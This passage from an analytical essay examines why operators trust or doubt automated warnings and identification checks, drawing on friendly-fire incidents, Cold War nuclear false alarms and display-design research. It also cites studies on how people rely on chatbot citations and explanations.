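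The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning subordinates speaking up firmly when a senior is about to make a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. A reader of the summary alone would think the crew had failed to question good information, but part of the trouble was that nobody had told them the information was bad. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, came closer to acknowledging this in his comments on the report. He admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk, including the state of the equipment, and wrote that an accurate assessment "would have inspired a questioning attitude".

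Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary written before the investigation finished, claims that CEC was down that night, that the ship knew and did not report it, and that a working CEC would have ruled out the shootdown. The last claim is too strong. Investigators found that IFF replies were not matching CEC tracks, so a friendly jet could have had a good track but no identity.

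The public record of another recent case is much thinner. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during combat with Iran in March 2026. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service counted the aircraft as friendly-fire losses. No inquiry is known to have published findings on the identification checks.

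### Trusting a warning and trusting silence

Gettysburg doesn't quite fit the usual picture of automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's wrong answer. The crew trusted the absence of a friendly label. In the published accounts, the ship's system displayed "unknown", and people decided the contact was a missile.

In papers from the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist who studies warnings, distinguished two kinds of trust in a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system warns of a danger, and reliance means behaving as if there is no danger while it is silent. Someone who leaves the building whenever the smoke alarm sounds is complying with it, and someone who sleeps soundly because it is quiet is relying on it. A person can do a great deal of one and little of the other.

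Too much reliance on a smoke alarm leads people to do nothing when they should act, but too much reliance on IFF can lead a crew to fire when it should wait. IFF detects friends, so a crew that relies on it takes no reply to mean that no friend is there.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students other work to do while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms. So people adjust their compliance to experience, although matching the percentage is rarely the best policy. If missing a real fire is far worse than checking a false alarm, it is better to answer every alarm even when only a quarter are true.

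Dixon and Wickens examined reliance as well as compliance in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for equipment failures with the help of an automated alert. When the alert tended to miss failures, the participants' other tasks suffered, which suggests they were watching the gauges themselves because they no longer trusted its silence. When it tended to give false alarms, they handled the failures less well.

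The two kinds of trust are not fully independent. In a later experiment with 32 students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. One explanation is that false alarms are conspicuous, so people take them as a sign that the whole system is poor. If so, a crew that had seen many false missile tracks and regarded tracking and IFF as parts of one system might also give less weight to IFF silence.

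People in these experiments could learn from the machine's mistakes because they met them repeatedly within an hour or so. Gettysburg's new watch team did not know the current state of the set it was relying on. A general caution might not have been enough, since the one Skitka gave her students did not stop them relying on their aid's silence. But being told that the set was failing that night would have removed the reason to rely on its silence.

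### "No reply" and "not checked"

A display can help by showing separately whether a check passed, failed or was not run. The label "unknown" combines the last two, although the table shows that they call for different conclusions. Silence multiplies the odds of a threat by 50 if the set is working, but does not change them if the set is dead.

For IFF, "no reply" is a more accurate name for the middle state than "failed", which suggests that the aircraft has done something suspicious. The third state could read "not checked: IFF fault". The old Stinger set made much the same distinction with its beeps.

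The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows the harm a display can do when it looks the same under different conditions. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve closed. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

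Adding a "not run" state to a display is easier than making it reliable, because the system has to detect that its own check has failed. A self-test that confirms the transmitter is working may miss software that is losing the replies, and some of Gettysburg's faults were of this kind. Recording when the system last received a correct reply from any known friend is more robust. "No reply; last good reply from another aircraft 20 seconds ago" justifies far more suspicion than the same message with a time of three hours. Positive results need a timestamp too, because an old reply could make an object look friendly long after the evidence has expired.

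If a fault is intermittent, the designer must also choose how many lost replies should trigger "not checked". A sensitive setting will often discard silence from a working set, which is valuable evidence during a heavy attack. A crew that then sees "not checked" on half its tracks may hesitate over real missiles or learn to ignore the label. A less sensitive setting will leave some crews trusting a set that loses one reply in ten, which in the table cuts the value of silence by more than 80%.

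Showing the fault beside each track helps mainly when the watch changes. Gettysburg's new operators could have seen the problem without depending on the people they relieved. But a label does little if the rules still let a crew treat anything without a friendly reply as a target. A "not checked" label would have to trigger a different procedure, such as calling the carrier to ask which aircraft were still airborne.

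That question would also have exposed the Gettysburg crew's other false belief, that every friendly aircraft had landed. A label alone might not have, because operators convinced of this could have read "not checked: IFF fault" and concluded that the check was no longer needed.

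## When has a check helped operators to doubt?

During several false missile warnings in the Cold War, American officers correctly concluded that there was no attack because satellites and radars had not detected one. They had good reason to think those sensors were working, and a real attack would have set them off. These incidents are some of the best evidence that checks can strengthen an operator's doubt. On USS Gettysburg, by contrast, the crew took the lack of a signal from a faulty identification system as a sign of an enemy.

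### An attack that only the computer saw

NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, assessed missile warnings at its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers sent the results to three other command posts: the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, a command centre in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the system, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, also sent their data straight to all four posts. An officer outside NORAD could therefore compare NORAD's conclusion with some of the evidence for it.

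On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display and went out automatically to the other posts. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards a memorandum in which Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was not real, but that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, and NORAD's staff began to notice at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them showed nothing and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally.

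An operations director at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Within six minutes of the first alarm, the participants had judged the warning false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured to NORAD's formal assessment. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that, in the meantime, ten fighters had taken off because of the alarm, as had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

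A rough calculation shows why officers found it so persuasive that the satellites and radars detected nothing. Suppose that working sensors would miss an attack by hundreds of missiles one time in 100, though the real rate is probably lower. When there is no attack, they almost always detect nothing. Detecting nothing therefore divides the odds of an attack by about 100, so an officer who had put the chance at 50% would now put it at about 1%. Most officers probably started below 50%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm at the time, which made people sceptical from the beginning.

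The officers could reject the warning without knowing what had caused it. NORAD tried for months to reproduce the fault but failed. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

Brown told Carter that the incident was reassuring overall, since people had overridden a computer's error. He had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Scott Sagan was less comforted in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries. During a test, the satellites would have detected a real launch, and the check that exposed the false warning might have seemed to support it. Such a coincidence was plausible, since in March 1980 Soviet submarines launched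 four missiles in a training exercise, and the path of one was odd enough to cause another threat assessment conference.

### Zeros that turned into twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so these routine checks produced false warnings.

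Brown described what followed in another memorandum to Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the Maryland centre's showed 9,000, but only for about six seconds, and nobody reacted. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, less than two minutes after the first display. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the start, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

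Air Force personnel told the senators' investigation that every post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The lack of detections was easy to notice because the same boards displayed both the sensors' data and NORAD's count. The personnel knew the data were wrong by the time they spoke, and may have remembered their doubt as earlier or firmer than it was. But SAC's call to NORAD suggests that somebody at SAC questioned the display almost at once.

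The computers displayed two sets of evidence side by side but did little of this checking themselves. People noticed that the two sets did not match. So the NORAD cases support giving operators independent evidence more directly than they support letting a machine do the comparison.

They also show that doubt can have little effect on what an organisation does. Brown explained that SAC started its engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers still on the ground would not survive an attack. The senators thought this was prudent. The alert's 33-minute length is harder to explain. By the senators' account, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident, although everyone already thought the data were false. The conference triggered its own procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

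NORAD then installed a software trap to catch a repeat of the error, and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the fault came back and the trap failed to identify it. SAC's crews started their engines again. The timeline in *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper from the office of NORAD's deputy chief of staff, shows that the officers needed only a two-minute conference this time, but false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false number appeared.

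Afterwards, the military changed the rule that SAC's duty officer must alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD also got a display of the messages it was sending, because it had not been able to see the false numbers on the other posts' screens. These changes gave officers some authority to act on their doubt, since a mismatch could now stop the bombers from starting their engines.

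Official assessments of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because the senators were writing about a nuclear launch and GAO may have meant steps well short of one.

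### Knowing what the system gets wrong

On 6 March 1980, NORAD again sent out test data as real, for much the same reason as in November 1979. An operator at a satellite ground station in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position during a test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that everyone concerned recognised the problem immediately. In November, the false attack had taken several minutes to dismiss. For the March test, the organisers had told all the users 72 hours in advance, kept a voice line open between them, and switched on warning lights in the command centre.

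General knowledge of the warning system also helped. In June 1978 a radar called PARCS, which tracks missiles near the end of their flight, reported an attack. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told his superior that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because satellites and then other radars should have detected the missiles before PARCS did. The conference on the warning ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer error.

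A harder case came on 3 October 1979, when one of three radars on the West Coast reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) states that the radar reported the missile "with high confidence" and that the Pentagon's duty officer considered starting a conference at the highest level, which was technically required. According to Hart and Goldwater, nobody had ever convened one. A memorandum from the same day documents that the officers on duty did not treat the radar report as settling the matter.

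### The alarm that passed its checks

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov decided that the alarm was false. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

If Petrov's account is right, he doubted a warning that the computer had already checked and confirmed. He told the BBC in 2013 that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of verification, and that the computer gave this alert the highest possible reliability rating. He also said that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack.

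Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alarm. The best known, which Kimball (2019) repeats, is that a real American attack would have involved far more missiles. He also said the system was new and not fully reliable, and that he found it hard to believe a target could really pass all those levels of verification in the circumstances. New sensors tend to produce surprises. When infrared sensors were first in use, people took a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an enemy laser attack on a satellite, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

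Petrov also doubted the warning because the ground radars had detected nothing. This was weaker evidence than the lack of sensor detections at NORAD. Radars on Soviet territory cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after a satellite detects its launch, so they would have shown nothing at first even in a real attack. The lack of radar detections became stronger evidence as the minutes passed. Petrov said he was not completely sure until the missiles' expected arrival time had passed.

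Yuri Votintsev, the general Petrov answered to, disclosed the false alarm in the 1990s and confirmed that Petrov had acted correctly. But we have only Petrov's word, from interviews he gave 15 years or more after the event, for what he was thinking, how sure he was and how much weight he gave each reason. The number of verification levels also seems to come only from him. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched on the evidence of a single warning system, although the mission had its own reasons for saying so.

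If Petrov's account is accurate, he used information that the check had not, as the operator in the earlier worked example had to. The levels of verification probably all examined data from the same satellites, so something that looked enough like a rocket could pass them all. Further processing of that data could not have shown how an American president would start a war. But Petrov's expectation about that could also have misled him. An enemy might fire a few missiles first to destroy command centres, and an officer who ruled out small attacks would then have dismissed a real one.

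### Crying wolf

After the June alarms, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It is the basis of another argument for automated checks, that removing false alarms restores attention to the remaining warnings. Suppose a crew has ten minutes to deal with 20 warnings, or 30 seconds for each. If a check correctly removes 16, the crew has two and a half minutes for each of the other four, which may be enough to call another unit.

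Laboratory experiments support the first half of this argument, that false alarms do harm. In the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) described in the previous section, students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch a simulated system for failures. An aid prone to false alarms harmed their overall performance more than one prone to missing failures.

But real air traffic controllers did not behave this way. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and co-workers, 2009) analysed 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close together. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course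 before the alert sounded.

The likely explanation is that controllers watch the aircraft themselves. They already understand the situation when an alert comes, so they can ignore a false one without learning to ignore all of them. The students in the laboratory were busy with another task and depended much more on the aid. If this is right, removing false alarms will restore the most attention where operators cannot easily check an alarm themselves.

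Missile warning officers were somewhere in between. They could not see a missile, but they could see the sensor data, and they had plenty of practice with false indications. By Hart and Goldwater's count, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, or about seven conferences a day. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of a disturbing "complacency" in handling false alerts. But SAC started its engines on 6 June as readily as it had three days earlier. This is only weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because the duty officer was following a standing instruction and might have done the same whether or not he believed the warning.

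Even where the argument holds, an operator can pay better attention without doubting more. If a check removes 16 false warnings and leaves one real and three false, the share of true warnings rises from 5% to 25%. An operator who notices this should believe each remaining warning more. She will doubt the false ones better only if she uses the extra two minutes to examine something the check did not cover.

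### Why near misses cannot give a success rate

Petrov and the officers who dismissed the NORAD alarms are famous because they doubted the warnings. If someone had believed a false warning and launched, there would have been a nuclear war, and perhaps nobody would have been left to write its history. So every history of nuclear false alarms will report that operators rejected them, whether operators reject nearly all such warnings or have so far been lucky.

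The sample is also small. None of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 went any further, but officers with a 10% chance of wrongly escalating each time would still have got all four right about two times in three. With a 50% chance, they would have done so one time in 16.

Minor incidents are missing for a different reason. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of warnings caused by computer or communications faults, although its staff thought there were two or three a year. According to the National Security Archive, the public did not know about the 28 May alarm until the Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012. Officers may have rejected many false warnings so easily that nobody wrote them down. Leaving these out makes operators look less successful than they were. The survival problem has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which is larger.

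The Patriot shootdowns have the opposite bias, because investigators studied them after doubt had failed. We therefore cannot estimate how often either kind of operator catches a false warning by comparing Petrov with the crews of 2003. The comparison can show which conditions made doubt easier, and three differences stand out.

The American warning officers had data from other kinds of sensors, which reached them by a route that bypassed the fault. In both 1979 and 1980, the error arose in NORAD's computers or communications, downstream of the sensors. The Patriot crews of 2003 had almost no independent evidence of this kind.

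They also knew more about how their system failed. By 6 June everyone had seen the system report missiles that didn't exist three days before, and Petrov says he knew his satellites were unreliable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learnt nothing comparable in training.

The biggest difference was probably the time available. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, although one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. In 1979 officers needed about a minute to notice that something was wrong and up to six to resolve it. SAC could also act on a warning it doubted by starting engines and switching them off later. The crew watching the Tornado had about a minute to choose between firing and leaving its radar exposed to what looked like an incoming missile.

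## Should a check show its verdict or its evidence?

In June 1980, the officers who rejected NORAD's false attack warnings had the missile count and the sensor data on the same boards. According to Riggs, the crew that fired on the F/A-18 in 2003 saw a missile symbol and an indication that several batteries were tracking it, and nobody opened the tab with the flight data. Both groups saw a machine's conclusion, but only the 1980 officers could compare it with the evidence without pressing anything.

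A designer can show the crew what the sensors found ("two Patriot radars hold this track"), what the system concludes ("ballistic missile") or what to do about it ("engage"). Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* uses a simpler division, common in research on displays. A command display gives an instruction without the reasons for it, and a status display describes the situation, including the reasons. A bare label such as "ballistic missile, confirmed" fits neither definition well, because it gives neither an instruction nor reasons. In a battery set to automatic, it still leads to a launch unless somebody objects.

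### Orders and descriptions

Crocoll and Coury (1990) made one of the earliest comparisons in *Status or Recommendation*. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task with the help of an imperfect aid. One group received status information about each aircraft, another a recommendation, and a third both. When the aid was right, all three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, performance suffered least in the group with status information alone, so adding status information to a recommendation did not cancel the harm of a bad one.

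Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested the same difference on pilots flying into ice. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, which showed how to set the controls, and nine had no aid. Each of the 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches.

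When the aid was right, both displays helped. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was largest with the command display and with unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder, who had only nine pilots in each group, concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, used a military task in which people matched friendly weapons to enemy targets. One aid listed the possible pairings with the relevant data. Three others also evaluated the pairings, by ranking them all, showing the best few or showing only the best one. When the automation was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. When it was wrong, accuracy fell more with each of the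 three evaluating aids than with the plain list. This difference appeared when the automation was right 80% of the time, but not 60%. People seem to have relied most on advice from the more reliable automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

Hutchins and colleagues cite an explanation from Andre and Wickens. A person normally works out what is happening and then chooses a response, but someone checking an order has to work backwards from the response to the situation that would justify it. An officer whose screen reads "engage" would have to list for himself the reasons for engaging, and few people under pressure will do that.

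In all three experiments, a description was safer than an order when the aid was wrong. The experiments are less informative about a check marked "confirmed", because a display that locates the ice on the tail still gives the pilot the machine's conclusion without the measurements behind it. To learn whether people question a conclusion better when they can see its basis, researchers have to vary the basis shown and keep the conclusion the same.

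### For, against and assumed

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher name a second incident that prompted the work, in which another American ship, USS Stark, failed to identify a real threat. A display that only made officers more suspicious of warnings would have addressed just the error made on the Vincennes.

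The Navy began by testing experienced officers on existing equipment in simulated missions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their initial assessment of a track throughout the exercise regardless of new information. The Vincennes crew had also reported the airliner as descending while it climbed.

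The TADMUS researchers then built a prototype display designed to filter the data as little as possible. Officers who tried early versions said they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage. The part closest to a corroboration check was a panel called "basis for assessment". When an officer selected a track, the panel showed the system's assessment and listed separately the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and the assumptions behind it. The officer could switch from "threat" to "non-threat" and see how the same data fitted the other explanation.

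The panel's cleverest feature was its display of assumptions. To treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption on the screen can prompt the officer to check it, for example by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The panel also showed which data were missing, so officers didn't have to notice the gaps themselves.

Eight teams of expert officers tested the prototype in a simulated combat information center. Each team ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks, two with the prototype beside the usual displays and two with the usual displays alone. With the prototype, the teams picked out more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, though not late in it, when the dangerous tracks may have become obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take defensive measures in time against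 imminent threats, and they needed fewer messages to exchange and clarify data. They did not act more aggressively, since they did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar, which is a provocative act.

This is encouraging, but the test can't show that the evidence panel produced the result, because the researchers lacked the resources to test each part of the prototype separately. Officers were looking at the prototype in about two-thirds of the observations, mostly at the parts built for quick decisions, such as the track's recent path. They said the evidence panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. These are expert opinions about a panel the officers used less than the others. The test also didn't compare showing evidence with showing a verdict, because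 it compared the prototype with the Navy's existing displays, and the prototype itself labelled each track a threat or a non-threat. Two years later, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, added that significant work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them.

Liebhaber and Feher found two further weaknesses. Experienced Navy officers thought the algorithm behind the panel was too simple, and contrary evidence did not make such officers start their judgment of an aircraft again. They formed an idea of what kind of aircraft it was, then typically checked 6 to 13 of 18 possible cues, beginning with its origin and IFF response. When a cue didn't fit, they kept their original idea and fitted the cue into it, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for the mismatch. An officer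 who does this can read a list of counter-evidence carefully and still find a reason to dismiss each item.

They proposed a display that would make this harder. Each cue's raw value would appear in the middle, with a bar on the left if the cue raised the threat rating and on the right if it lowered it. A longer bar would mean a larger effect. An officer could then see, for example, that altitude accounted for most of an aircraft's rating. The design followed officers' preferences but had not yet had a usability study.

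Their improved algorithm also has a problem as a check, because they built it to imitate experienced officers. Its ratings correlated 0.71 with those of 17 such officers, which makes it useful for ranking a long list of tracks. But if an officer is wrong because officers in general give too much weight to an aircraft's origin, the algorithm will probably make the same mistake, and its agreement will add little.

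### What the reasoning does to agreement

An Australian group that includes Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft has run some of the cleanest tests of showing a machine's reasoning, which researchers call automation transparency. In the group's experiments, students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, and an aid called the Recommender suggests one.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students completed 200 such missions, taking at most 25 seconds on each. They had to weigh how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others would detect it and how much fuel it would burn, after allowing for conditions such as rain on its route. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions because it had missed one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

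For half the missions, the students saw little beyond the advice and the weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw graphs of its calculations, which revealed its mistakes. If the Recommender had left out the rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing from the graph but still on the map.

Seeing the calculations made students better at accepting good advice. They also made correct decisions faster and found the work easier. But they rejected bad advice no more often than before, even though the error was visible, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender overall. If the same thing happened with missile warnings, showing crews the machine's reasoning would help them believe true warnings faster but wouldn't help them catch false ones.

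An earlier experiment by the group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), may help explain why. Before each block of missions, the researchers told participants how reliable the aid would be. Seeing the aid's reasoning helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected a less reliable aid, but not when they expected a very reliable one. People may look for mistakes in a machine's reasoning only if they already suspect there are some. If so, showing the reasoning may help little in a well-screened warning system, because its operators have little reason to suspect mistakes.

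Other results are mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people got better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones as transparency increased. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 study in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice. Whether transparency helps people reject bad advice therefore seems to depend on the task and the display.

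If people accept recommendations too readily, a designer could remove them and show only the information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation and the information separately. Participants who received no recommendation seemed to study the extra information more closely, but those who received one decided faster and more accurately. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, perhaps because people need a proposal to test the information against. This is the best evidence against showing a crew only findings. However, the task required people to combine several numbers at once, where a machine's calculation helps most, whereas noticing that two reports come from the same kind of radar requires no arithmetic.

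Another compromise is to put the evidence behind a button. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants choose how much reasoning to see. They chose the fuller version on 41% of missions, more often when a mission looked difficult. Raising a mission's stated risk did not affect their choice, and being able to choose did not make them more accurate. The risks were imaginary, so soldiers might behave differently. Still, a clear missile symbol makes a decision with enormous stakes look easy, and participants opened the extra information less often when a mission looked easy. Evidence about a doubtful match between sensors should therefore be on the main screen.

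### Citations that support nothing

Many chatbots and AI search tools attach links or citations to their answers. These give the reader evidence, since the reader can open the source and check, but readers may treat the citation itself as a mark of approval.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had people ask a live chatbot questions and varied whether its answers had zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

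In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population, Li and Aral (2025) also found that links and citations raised trust in AI search results, even when the references were wrong or invented. However, reported trust is weaker evidence than what people do with an answer.

In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that people relied more on a chatbot's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the chatbot provided sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. So sources can support doubt by giving the reader something to compare with the machine's account, whereas a fluent explanation mainly makes the machine more persuasive.

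A mark such as "verified" gives the reader less than a citation does, because it has no source to open. It can also change how people see unmarked items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe headlines with no warning, as if somebody had checked and passed them. Adding "verified" marks to some of the true headlines removed the effect, probably because readers could then see that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. A separate "not checked" label would prevent the same misunderstanding with IFF.

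Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested fairly directly whether people do better with raw findings or a machine's judgement. They asked 80 online workers to decide whether factual claims were true. Some read passages retrieved by a search, and others read ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict. The two groups were similarly accurate. Those who read the explanation were faster, but they tended to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong. Having ChatGPT argue both sides reduced this overreliance, but neither that nor showing the passages and the explanation together did better than the passages alone.

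On this evidence, people are slower with search results and about as accurate on average, but they are better protected when the machine is wrong. Other people had written the online workers' passages, so the passages were also independent of the machine's reasoning. The graphs in the vehicle experiments showed the machine's own reasoning, which may partly explain why they helped so little against its mistakes.

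### The F/A-18 warning, shown two ways

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot batteries reported the track that led to the loss of the F/A-18, and the command centre agreed with them. A simple check might have displayed "Ballistic missile. Confirmed by two units."

The word "confirmed" implies that somebody has already settled what the object is, and it invites questions about what to do next, such as how long the crew has before impact and whether the launchers are ready. In Hawley's version of events, the tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready.

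An evidence display could use the same two reports. In the version below, the two Patriot detections come from Central Command's account. The other entries are illustrative, because nobody has published what data the other sources held at that moment.

| Line on the screen | Question it invites |
|---|---|
| Detected by: Battery A, Patriot radar; Battery B, Patriot radar | Has any other kind of sensor seen it? |
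| Command centre: no detection of its own | Are we counting its agreement as a third report? |
| Already used to classify the track: speed, descent | What do we know that the computer hasn't used? |
| Shared causes: same radar type, same software, possible interference | Could one fault have produced both reports? |
| Missing: satellite launch report (area covered); AWACS (not asked) | Why did no satellite see a launch? Who can call AWACS? |

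The line about shared causes keeps the operator from treating two reports as twice as good as one. In the earlier worked example, a second sensor that shared half of the first one's false alarms raised the chance of a real missile only to 30%. The line about missing sources matters more. Suppose the satellites would report 90% of real launches from that area and almost never report one that had not happened. If they reported nothing, the odds would fall by a factor of about ten, taking the chance of a real missile from 30% to about 4%. The line also has to include whether the satellites were covering the area, because if they weren't, the chance would stay at 30%.

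The entry for data already used prevents another kind of double counting, like that of the IFF silence before the Tornado shootdown. On the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, a soldier who opened the tab and saw that the track was moving at missile speed might have felt reassured. But if the track was a ghost, that speed was probably one reason the computer had classified it as a missile.

If, as Postol conjectures, one radar was picking up the other's pulses, a crew could also test for a ghost by having the second radar briefly stop transmitting, which should make the ghost disappear from the first screen. A crew that believed a missile was coming would reasonably hesitate to ask for this, since one fewer radar would be watching the missile if it were real.

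The evidence display also has weaknesses. It can list only the shared causes its designers know about. Before the war, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. A display designed at the time might well have left the line for shared causes blank, which would have looked reassuring. The display also needs to group related evidence. If it listed speed, altitude, heading and descent separately for each battery, the crew would see eight items in favour of a missile, all from one type of radar. The experiments on correlation neglect suggest that many people would treat the eight as independent, and the experiments on random citations suggest that a long list would impress some people who had not read it.

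### When there is only a minute

One objection to showing the evidence is that nobody can read five lines while a missile is approaching. The Tornado crew had about a minute, and the second battery's report on the F/A-18 came seconds after the first. A short verdict is quick to read, and with a real ballistic missile a few seconds of delay may be fatal. Gegoff and colleagues' participants also did better with a recommendation than without one, so removing it would worsen performance even if reading the evidence took no extra time.

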